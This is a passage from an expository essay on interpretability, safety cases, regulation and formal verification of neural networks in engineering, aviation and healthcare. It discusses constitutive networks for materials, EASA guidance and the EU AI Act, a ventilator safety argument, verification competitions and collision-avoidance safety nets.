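In New York, the team gained more from reading its models than from choosing between algorithms, because reading them exposed errors in the data. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the COMPAS result has little bearing on model capacity. All four comparisons date from 2019 or earlier, so they don't measure the gap between readable models and today's networks.

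The Rashomon set also matters for safety because its models fit the data about equally well but may behave differently elsewhere. The lane-change networks that Cheng and colleagues trained on the same data had very different worst cases. When two models have similar test accuracy, an engineer has good reason to choose the one that a person can check.

### A network made of energy terms

Mechanics suits this approach because specialists have already worked out which features are meaningful. Since 2021, Kevin Linka, Ellen Kuhl and others have used them to build constitutive artificial neural networks (CANNs). *CANN-EUCLID* (2026) cites applications to brain, skin, muscle and heart tissue. For an elastic material such as rubber, a typical CANN works as follows:

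1. **Inputs.** The network receives two strain invariants, which it calculates from the stretches λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ in three perpendicular directions: I₁ = λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² and I₂ = λ₁²λ₂² + λ₂²λ₃² + λ₃²λ₁². Rotating the material does not change them. Both equal 3 when the material is undeformed.
2. **Units.** Each unit takes I₁ − 3 or I₂ − 3, raises it to the first or second power, and either passes it on directly or puts it through an exponential. This gives eight possible terms, several of which appear in established material laws.
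3. **Energy.** The network multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results to get the stored energy per unit volume, ψ. The terms have no units, so these weights are in units of stress, such as megapascals (MPa). Training can push unnecessary weights to zero.
4. **Stress.** Software calculates the stress from the slope of the energy with respect to the deformation.

Some physical laws then hold by construction, whatever weights training produces. Rotating the material cannot change the predicted energy, because it doesn't change the inputs. Stretching the material and returning it to its original shape also cannot create energy, because the stress comes from a stored energy that depends only on the current deformation. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* (2026) adds that CANNs give zero stress and zero energy in the undeformed state.

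Suppose training leaves two terms:

ψ = w₁(I₁ − 3) + w₂(I₂ − 3)

If someone pulls a bar of this material to a stretch λ and its volume stays constant, the force per unit of original area is

P = 2(λ − 1/λ²)(w₁ + w₂/λ)

This is the Mooney–Rivlin law. Its slope at λ = 1 is the bar's initial stiffness, 6(w₁ + w₂). With w₁ = 0.15 MPa and w₂ = 0.05 MPa, the stiffness is 1.2 MPa, which an engineer can check with a ruler and a set of weights. If w₂ were zero, the law would reduce to the Neo-Hooke law with μ = 2w₁.

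But suppose a second training run gives w₁ = 0.10 and w₂ = 0.10. The initial stiffness is still 1.2 MPa, and at 5 per cent stretch the two predictions differ by only 1.2 per cent, which many laboratories could not detect. Now stretch a sheet of the material to twice its size in both directions, as in an inflating balloon. The stress becomes

P = 2(λ − 1/λ⁵)(w₁ + λ²w₂)

which is 1.38 MPa for the first set of weights and 1.97 MPa for the second, or 43 per cent more. Both models are readable and fit the small pull test, but at least one of them is dangerously wrong about the balloon. Reading the formula does not tell the engineer which one, but it does show that the second term grows much faster in two-way stretching, so that is the test to run next.

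### Turning learned curves into formulas

A CANN can only use the terms its designer provides. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (CKANs)* (Abdolazizi, Aydin and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this limit. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies an adjustable curve instead of a single weight, and the units only add the results. A theorem shows that curves and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. Because each curve has only one input, a person can plot it.

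The constitutive version still takes invariants or stretches as inputs and gives energy as its output, so it keeps the physical constraints. A penalty during training removes curves that contribute little. Software then replaces each remaining curve with the function that fits it best, after shifting and scaling, from a library that includes powers and exponentials, and this produces a formula.

Abdolazizi and colleagues trained four versions of a readable model on Treloar's classic measurements of rubber, which cover three kinds of stretching. They then tested them on Kawabata's measurements of nearly identical rubber, stretched by independent amounts in two directions. All four versions accounted for at least 99.6 per cent of the variation in the training data, but their errors on the new data differed widely. The version that used both stretches and invariants did best, and the one that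 used only I₁ and I₂ did worst. This tested extrapolation, but it compared only readable models, so it doesn't show how an unconstrained network would have done.

The formulas need careful reading. The version with only invariants produced

ψ = a(bI₁ + cI₂ + 1)³ + d exp(eI₁)

with a = 468 MPa. That looks like a stiffness, but b is only about 0.0001. Differentiating the formula gives an initial shear stiffness of about 0.32 MPa, more than a thousand times smaller than a. The most accurate version contains a 32nd power, which an engineer can differentiate but would struggle to relate to anything in the rubber.

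In another experiment, the network dropped I₂ from its formulas for a silicone. Abdolazizi and colleagues point out that this is more likely because all the tests pulled the material in one direction, where I₁ already determines I₂, than because of a property of silicone.

Ji, Abdolazizi and colleagues (2026), in *Inelastic Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, extended the method to materials whose stress depends on their history. They used one network for the stored energy and another for the dissipation potential, which governs how the lasting or slowly recovering part of the deformation develops. They first tested the method on artificial data from a known law:

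| Term in the stored energy | True law | Formula found by first method | Formula found by second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified I₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Modified I₂ | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Volume change | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The two methods differ in how they step the material's history forward in time. Both produced formulas that predicted the stresses well, but the first method's formula had an I₂ term in place of the true I₁ term. At small deformations, Ji and colleagues' modified I₂ grows about 2.6 times as fast as their modified I₁, so a coefficient of 0.22 on the I₂ term has roughly the same effect as 0.57 on the I₁ term. Both formulas also included a dissipation term that the true law did not contain. A formula can therefore be readable and accurate but still misrepresent the underlying mechanism.

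Readability did make another fault easy to find. For a polymer tested between 0 and 80 °C, Ji and colleagues describe part of the temperature effect with two quadratic curves that are supposed to join smoothly at 40 °C. With the printed coefficients, the curves don't meet, and the stored energy in that part of the model jumps by about a third. This is probably a misprint, but anyone with a calculator can find it before putting the formula into a finite element program. A similar jump inside a network with 200,000 parameters would be much harder to spot.

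Converting the trained networks for two real polymers into formulas modestly increased their errors, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that conventional networks can still be more accurate in some cases. Widening the network or keeping more terms could often reduce the error, but it made the formulas longer and harder to read. Making the network deeper did not improve the fit much in their preliminary trials. For one of the polymers, they trained on the largest stretch and tested on smaller ones, so that result does not show that the model can extrapolate.

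*Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* identifies the same trade-off in a related task, fitting a material law to measurements of a whole specimen. It reports that no earlier model had combined flexibility during training with a closed formula that met every physical requirement.

### Constraints without readability

A network can obey physical laws even if nobody can read it. Holthusen and Kuhl (2025), in *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains*, built such a network for materials that dissipate energy. In one dimension, the law they enforce is

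Σ × (rate of change of εᵢ) ≥ 0

where εᵢ is a history variable, such as plastic strain, and Σ is the force that drives it. In other words, the internal process can turn mechanical energy into heat but cannot create mechanical energy.

Holthusen and Kuhl set the rate equal to the slope of a function φ(Σ) that has its lowest point at zero. The slope is negative or zero when Σ is negative, and positive or zero when Σ is positive, so the product of the rate and Σ can never be negative. If φ = Σ², for example, the slope is 2Σ and the product is 2Σ². Their φ is a network with several layers whose architecture forces this kind of shape for any weights, so people can rely on the guarantee without reading the weights.

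However, the guarantee covers only that law, and the same network could predict half the correct stress without violating it. Readability guarantees nothing in advance, but it lets a person find faults that no designer thought to rule out, such as the jump at 40 °C.

Holthusen and Kuhl compared their constrained network with two recurrent networks without built-in physics. They simulated a plate with two elliptical holes, divided it into 2,130 elements and trained the networks on the stresses in 1,111 of them. For a material with the same properties in every direction, the constrained network closely matched the correct stresses in an element outside the training set. The unconstrained networks captured the general pattern, but their shear stresses oscillated.

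The comparison favours constraints, but it has limits. The test element came from the same plate under the same load, so it was similar to the training data. For that material, the constrained network also had a lower training error, of the order of 10⁻⁶ compared with 10⁻⁵. Holthusen and Kuhl concede that larger recurrent networks might do better. One of their two constrained versions predicted a shear stress in a direction where there should have been none, even though it obeyed the law on dissipation.

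Physics-guided networks with physically meaningful internal layers are partly readable and have softer constraints. *Identification of State Functions by Physically-Guided Neural Networks with Physically-Meaningful Internal Layers* (Ayensa-Jiménez, Doweidar and colleagues, 2020) assigns certain layers to quantities that are hard to measure, such as stress. Known laws, such as the balance of forces, connect these layers to the measured inputs and outputs, and the rest of the network learns the material's unknown rule. The designer decides before training where a physical quantity will appear, whereas Koeppe and colleagues had to search for plastic strain after training.

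The training process minimises

prediction error + p × (violation of the known law)²

A larger p penalizes violations more heavily but doesn't prevent them, so the law holds only approximately, and nothing enforces it for new inputs. Ayensa-Jiménez and colleagues report that their networks nevertheless trained faster, needed less data and extrapolated better than unconstrained ones.

### Where ready-made terms run out

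A camera that helps an aircraft land produces a grid of pixels, and no one has a list of runway terms comparable to I₁ and I₂. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* raises the general objection that readable models cannot adequately represent many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. That argument is strong in medicine, but a good average is less reassuring in aviation, where one rare failure can kill everyone on board.

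Rudin agrees that a short formula of pixels would make no sense and offers the bird-recognition network as an alternative. During training, the network stores parts of example images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new image, it scores how closely parts of the image resemble the stored ones and adds up the scores to choose a species, so the explanation is part of the calculation. However, an ordinary deep network still computes the resemblance scores, so only the last step is interpretable by design. A person can see that the network matched a bird's head to the stored one, but not whether it did so because of the beak or the lighting.

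People can misread simple models too. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and argues that even models with that label need explanations. For example, a decision tree might shut down a pump if either the temperature or the pressure is too high. If the tree checks temperature first, one of its paths shuts down the pump when the temperature is normal and the pressure is high. An operator reading that path might conclude that the normal temperature is part of the reason, when high pressure is enough by itself. Such mistakes are harder to notice in a tree with dozens of branches. Experiments have also found that people misjudge transparent models.

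Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. If the weaker rule were applied to capacity, developers would have to show what a larger network can do that an interpretable model cannot. Koeppe and colleagues' networks would fail that test because each of their materials already had an exact law with at most three parameters. A network that finds runways in camera images would be much more likely to pass.

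## The case for explanation as one part of a safety argument

A network that finds runways in camera images may outperform every readable model, but someone still has to show that it is safe to install. Safety engineers and regulators generally use an explanation of the network as evidence for some of the claims in a safety case, and rely on data checks, tests and limits on use for the others.

### What European aviation asks for

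EASA's approach to AI is a detailed example. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) groups its expectations under four themes: assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics. Assurance covers training data, verification, robustness tests and monitoring in service. Transparency and explainability cover the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. Much of that information does not come from looking inside the network. For example, the crew needs to know if a landing aid's training data included no snow-covered runways, which a heatmap would not show.

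EASA worked out the assurance part with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and then up through testing. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W-shaped version for machine learning:

1. Engineers set requirements for the system and the network.
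2. They collect and label data for training, for choosing between networks and for testing.
3. They decide which architectures to try and how to measure success.
4. They train the candidates and choose the best one.
5. They run the chosen network on the test data, estimate how it will perform on new inputs and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware.
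7. They check its speed, memory use and accuracy on that hardware.
8. They verify independently that the data were used correctly and match the requirements.
9. They verify that the whole system meets its requirements.

No step in this process requires anyone to explain the network. One aim of the project was to find the gaps, "if any", that explanation techniques could fill. Cima and colleagues identified contributions to assurance and to human-machine interaction, but added them to a process that already had its own evidence.

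Cima and colleagues stress that the conversion in the sixth step must not undo the performance guarantees established during development. It should also keep explanations valid, because a heatmap of the trained network is evidence about the installed one only if the conversion preserved the behaviour the heatmap describes.

### Separate explanations for engineers and crews

EASA's 2024 guidance distinguishes two kinds of explainability. It places explainability for development and investigation under AI assurance, and operational explainability under human factors, next to error management and interface design. An engineer therefore has to justify the first kind as evidence about the network and the second as part of a working cockpit or control room. The guidance spends about 38 pages on learning assurance and about eight on each kind of explainability. Page counts are a crude measure, but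 they suggest that EASA expects explanation to contribute less to the safety argument than learning assurance does.

Investigators also need good records, because they can't reconstruct why a network gave an output without knowing what input it received. In Halldale's training magazine article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that organisations would have to keep traceable records to support investigations.

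What an explanation can do in service depends on how much authority the system has. EASA's 2026 paper distinguishes four levels, and the last column below is an inference from its definitions:

| Level | What the system does | When an explanation could help the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not during operation |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Before the person decides |
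| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | While the person can still intervene |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Rarely or never |

EASA asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

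Level 1 is likely to matter most for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3 before 2035.

### The 2025 proposal and what happened next

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed turning its guidance into detailed specifications, in notice NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and that the consultation was to last three months. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as aiming for systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable".

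EASA told Halldale that it would initially cap how critical an AI system's function may be. A safety-related system could not keep learning in service, so developers would have to retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. Operational explanations would help users understand the system's limits and intervene safely.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants AI systems to meet the same standards as any other critical component. So the association treats explanation as a requirement on top of the existing ones.

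The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains only a general framework. EASA planned a second, in 2026, to connect that framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled two further consultations on AI trustworthiness, for the first and last quarters of 2026, and a decision on the first proposal in 2027. By the end of May, EASA's list of public consultations, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, had no second proposal on AI. EASA's September paper still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second. That month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains, so the second proposal was probably still in preparation.

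### What the EU AI Act adds

EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must describe its capabilities, limits and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output.

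These articles concern how a system is used. A provider could meet much of Article 13 with good instructions and honest performance figures, without explaining how the network works internally. Neither article limits a network's size or prescribes an explanation method.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The EU amended the timetable, and according to the software company IntuitionLabs, the start now depends on the European Commission confirming that standards and other support are available. The requirements must apply by 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as managing critical infrastructure, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that other new rules under the Act took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act affects aviation mainly through EASA, because Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation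 so that future aviation rules take the high-risk requirements into account.

### A safety argument for a ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) shows where explanations could fit in a safety case. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient on a ventilator will be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long keeps the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia.

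The model is a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small set of weights across different parts of its input. It uses 25 features, such as heart rate, oxygen levels and ventilator settings. Nobody has used it on patients, and the safety argument is deliberately incomplete.

The argument is a tree. Its top claim is that the model meets the safety requirement, which is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Extubation means removing the tube. The main claims below it are:

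| Claim | Evidence from explanation | Other evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None | None given | Whole claim left open |
| The choice of model balances performance and explainability | Post hoc methods are available | Comparison of six models | None marked |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training examples | None given | Other training choices |
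| The software is correctly built | None | None given | Whole claim left open |
| The model performs well | None | Comparison of six models | None marked |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals | Reasons for choosing the method | Only one patient tested |
| The model relies on clinically valid factors | Attribution | Medical literature and clinicians' judgement | None marked |

Jia and colleagues rely on established methods, such as formal specifications, test coverage and code analysis, to show that the software is correctly built. They see no role for explanation in this task.

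The study compared the models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. The convolutional network scored 0.923, and logistic regression, the best of the readable models, scored 0.827. The network therefore misordered 7.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 17.3 per cent for logistic regression.

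That is a large gain, and Jia and colleagues agree with Rudin that a readable model is preferable if it performs about as well. But the comparison leaves some doubt about how well they tuned the alternatives. An ordinary neural network scored only 0.784, below logistic regression. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, usually beats a single tree, but here the forest scored 0.748 and the single tree scored 0.808.

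**Influential training examples.** Some patients in the data needed the tube again within 48 hours. Jia and colleagues suspected that these failed extubations would teach the network to call patients ready too soon, so they trained one network with them and one without. Overall accuracy changed only slightly. They randomly picked one test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures correctly advised continued ventilation, while the other called the patient ready.

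To find out which training examples had caused the error, they used influence functions. These estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training example received slightly more weight, without retraining the network:

influence = −(slope of test error) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (slope of training example's error)

In a real network, the slopes are lists with one entry per parameter and the curvature is a matrix, but a model with one parameter shows the idea. Suppose the model always predicts 3, the average of its training values 1, 2 and 6, and the true test value is 2. If the error is half the squared difference, the curvature is 1 and the slope of the test error is 3 − 2 = 1. For the training value 6, the slope is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence is +3, and giving it more weight would increase the test error. The training value 1 has an influence of −2, so giving it more weight would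 reduce the test error.

Three of the 15 most harmful examples for the chosen patient were failed extubations. Among the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore left these patients out of the training data.

Their reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Three in 15 is hard to interpret without knowing the share of such patients in the whole dataset. They also analysed a patient for whom the network trained without failures happened to be right, and a patient for whom it was wrong might have supported the opposite conclusion. Counting how often each network wrongly classified a patient as ready across the whole test set would have addressed the safety requirement more directly. In actual use, nobody can exclude the patients whose extubation will fail, because nobody knows in advance who they are.

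To support the claim that the model relies on clinically valid factors, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. They averaged each feature's scores over the whole dataset. The most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen fraction supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The ranking agreed with published weaning criteria and clinicians' expectations.

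The reference input had the lowest recorded value of every feature, including blood pressure, heart rate and blood oxygen. No real patient is likely to resemble it, and a more typical reference could change the ranking.

The same ranking would also look clinically sensible if the network were detecting staff decisions instead of using the patient's condition. Jia and colleagues note that clinicians control the ventilator mode directly. Staff may switch modes because they already think a patient is nearly ready, so a network could score well by detecting that decision. Such a network would be a Clever Hans predictor, and it could fail in a hospital where staff have different habits.

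**Robustness.** A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that produces a different output. Jia and colleagues generated three for a 78-year-old patient whose output was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means continued ventilation:

| Feature | Actual patient | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure setting at end of breath | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
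| Ventilator mode | CMV/assist/AutoFlow | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
| Other changes | – | Breathing rate 24 to 26, arterial oxygen 124 to 108 | Six features | Blood oxygen saturation 98 to 96, breath volume 541 to 560 |
| Model output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Each version changes at least five features, and Jia and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness for this patient, though they acknowledge that one patient is not enough. The result doesn't establish robustness even for this patient, because it shows only that five changes are enough to flip the prediction. Proving that four or fewer cannot flip it would require an exhaustive search or formal verification.

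The table suggests that fewer changes might be enough. All three versions share the same new pressure setting, a completed breathing trial and a change of mode. The other changes in the first and third versions are small. If the three shared changes were enough by themselves, the network would be responding mainly to what staff had done, which the attribution scores might also indicate.

Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could help a doctor plan how to get a patient ready, but this use also needs care. Lowering the pressure setting may change the network's output without improving the patient's ability to breathe, and a doctor cannot decide that a breathing trial will succeed.

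They conclude that explanations are valuable but insufficient. Clinical trials will often be necessary, and developers must generate new explanations whenever they update the model. Researchers also disagree about how to evaluate explanation methods, which makes it hard to justify choosing one over another. Yet in their diagram, clinical validation depends entirely on the claims about robustness and valid factors, and the main evidence for both comes from explanations. A reviewer who rejected the attribution scores and the counterfactuals would have little evidence left for that part of the case.

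### Whether explanation earns a larger network

EASA's 2026 paper ties the amount of assurance to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. The account of the proposal in Halldale describes a limit on how critical the system's function may be. Neither allows a larger network in return for an explanation. Under both, a large network that suggests radio frequencies could face lighter requirements than a small one that helps land the aircraft.

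EASA recognises that capacity creates problems. Its 2024 guidance lists model complexity among the reasons people struggle to understand models. It also lists the trade-off between bias and variance, which means a model must be flexible enough to fit the real pattern but not so flexible that it fits noise. The guidance places this trade-off in the machine learning process, where developers can study it with data.

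The clearest relief in the 2026 paper is that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification (showing that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper offers no similar relief for a tool that explains its outputs.

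*Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) draws on the AI Act and guidance from EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. It takes a similar position, that good performance is insufficient without explainability, representative data, estimates of uncertainty, human oversight and predictable fallback systems.

The York argument comes closer to what Koeppe and colleagues propose. It justifies choosing an opaque network over logistic regression partly because post hoc methods are available to explain the network. But it is a research example that no regulator has adopted as a rule. It also relies on the methods being available, without showing at that point that they describe this network correctly. If availability were enough, it would justify almost any network, since some attribution methods work on any model.

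Jia and colleagues also draw a hexagon whose axes include performance, robustness and explainability, and suggest its area as a rough picture of safety. With this measure, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. That is useful for comparing designs, but their safety argument works differently. Its top claim needs all of its supporting claims to hold, so excellent explanations cannot make up for unsuitable data.

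### When evidence becomes reassurance

A critic can object that explanations in a safety case mostly reassure people who already want to approve the system. Developers choose the explanation method, the reference input and the examples, and clinicians or engineers then see familiar factors at the top of a list. Jia and colleagues cite a related criticism by Ghassemi and colleagues, that current methods describe what a model does but cannot show that it should do it, and reply that clinicians must use their own judgement for that. This would be hard in the ventilator example, where clinicians would have to notice that a sensible-looking ranking might reflect their own colleagues' decisions.

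A safety case can reduce this risk if it justifies the explanation as well as using it as evidence. The York argument already includes separate claims that the attribution and counterfactual methods were reasonable choices. But its reasons for choosing DeepLIFT are general, such as that the method can still give a feature a score where the network's output has levelled off and its slope is zero. A stronger case would add claims about this particular network, such as that the ranking holds for other reasonable reference inputs and would look different if the network had learned the wrong thing. It would also state which patients the explanations cover and mark any unsupported claim as open, as the York diagram already does for other claims.

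The next step for the ventilator model would be to test it on patients for whom staff had not yet changed the ventilator mode or run a breathing trial. If its accuracy fell sharply, developers would know that it depended on decisions the staff had already made. The attribution scores and counterfactuals are useful because they suggest this test, but the safety case would need the test's result.

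## The case for verification, testing and fallback systems instead

If developers need test results anyway, as they do for the ventilator model, they might skip the explanations and put the effort into testing. Engineers who take this view judge a network by how the whole system behaves within its declared conditions. They can prove limits on the network's outputs, test it, or add a second system that takes over when it is unreliable, all without understanding its internals.

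In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang argue that AI systems need provable guarantees where a wrong decision could cause harm. They show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel changes. An explanation might help a developer understand the mistake, but only a proof could show that no other single-pixel change has the same effect.

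### Proving limits on a network's outputs

Formal verification starts from a range of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The software proves the property for the whole range, finds a counterexample (an input that breaks it), or gives up. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two rectifier units:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

The output is y = a + b, and the property is that y never exceeds 1.5.

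The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and both a and b lie between 0 and 1. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the software can't prove the property.

The property still holds. When x is positive, b is zero, and when x is negative, a is zero, so y never exceeds 1. The bound of 2 is loose because the method treats a and b as independent and lets both reach 1 at once.

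One remedy for the failed proof is to split the range of x and prove the bound on each part, which is easy here. When x is between 0 and 1, b is zero, and when x is between −1 and 0, a is zero, and y is at most 1 in both cases. But a large network has so many combinations of on and off neurons that splitting may take impractically long.

A remedy that takes less computation is to bound each unit with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, a is never more than (1 + x)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the software adds the two lines, x cancels, giving y ≤ 1 without any splitting.

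Straight lines are not always this exact. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a network with four rectifier units, in which one output has a true maximum of 6. Plain ranges give an upper limit of 8 for that output, and straight lines give 7. The network would meet a requirement that the output stay below 6.5, but neither method could prove it without splitting.

The looseness also builds up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used plain ranges for part of the calculation on three digit-recognition networks and compared the results with straight-line bounds. The lower bounds were almost identical with two layers, but differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The looser bounds were still correct, but a bound that is hundreds of units too loose can't prove anything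 useful.

### The largest networks verified so far

Developers of verification software compare their tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. By the next year there were 13 tools and 24 main sets, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. The winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or about 94 per cent. A selection of its results shows what kinds of property it could handle:

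| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advisories over a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Limited error, or larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | Predicted distance is close to the requested one | 8 | 12 | 1 |
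| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classification in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after a slight change to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Verification tools have become much faster at solving the collision-avoidance problems. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

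A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's winner settled every problem for database and streaming networks with up to 37 million parameters, but failed on a fifth of the problems for image classifiers a tenth of that size. The classifiers have 3,072 inputs, compared with at most 308 for the database and streaming networks. The largest network in the competition is a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values.

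The 2026 report includes three pairs of image classifiers, each with a standard and a wider network, all trained to resist small changes to the pixels. In one pair, the wider network classified 85.4 per cent of ordinary images correctly, against 83.5 per cent for the standard one. But the share of images that it classified correctly and that were proved to stay correct under small changes was lower, at 60.3 per cent against 66.0. The verification software ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of images for the wider network, against 6.6 for the standard one. If all these undecided images were safe, the wider network would be the more robust, at 74.6 per cent against 72.6. In this pair, then, extra capacity made the network more accurate but left engineers less able to say how robust it was. In the other two pairs, widening changed the provable share by less than one percentage point.

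Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with more than a billion weights by dividing it between two graphics processors. But the network had only one hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use, not whether the network met a useful requirement.

A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from the winning tool, 58 from another and 94 from a third. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but an installed network rounds its numbers, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold on the real hardware. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that a certifier would have to trust only that program.

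### How much testing can show

Where proof is impractical, engineers can test, but the amount of testing grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. Suppose a system has a chance p of failing in any hour, and the hours are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n hours is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough hours to make this chance 5 per cent or less. That requires pn to be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

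n ≈ 3/p

Engineers can support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 hours with 30,000 hours without a failure, but aviation's rate of one in a billion hours requires three billion. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take 82 years to accumulate that many, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would restart the count unless the engineers could show that the earlier hours still applied.

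Simulation is faster, but the result depends on how well the simulator represents real service. The European Space Agency's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) points out that random simulations also leave the inputs between tested points unchecked. The project instead calculates rigorous limits on every path a spacecraft could take from a whole region of starting positions. For example, it can bound how close the spacecraft will come to another object. This is a proof about the spacecraft's motion, which matters more for safety than the network's output at any one moment.

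### Collision avoidance and the safety net

Aircraft collision avoidance shows how engineers can contain a network they do not understand. The newest system, ACAS X, advises pilots on how to avoid a nearby aircraft. Its developers modelled how two aircraft might move, calculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation, and stored the scores in a table. The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

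The raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (German Aerospace Center, August 2026) estimates that even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory. A current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table, but a network that gets even a few situations wrong might steer a pilot toward the other aircraft.

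A safety net keeps the network and removes its errors:

1. Engineers train a network to give the table's best advisory.
2. They run it on every situation in the table.
3. They store each situation that it gets wrong, with the correct advisory, in a smaller table.
4. In service, the system rounds the current encounter to the nearest stored situation and checks the smaller table first. It uses the network only if the situation is not there.

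The researchers trained and tested the network on the same complete table. The usual concern about memorising the training data does not apply, because the network will never receive an input outside that table.

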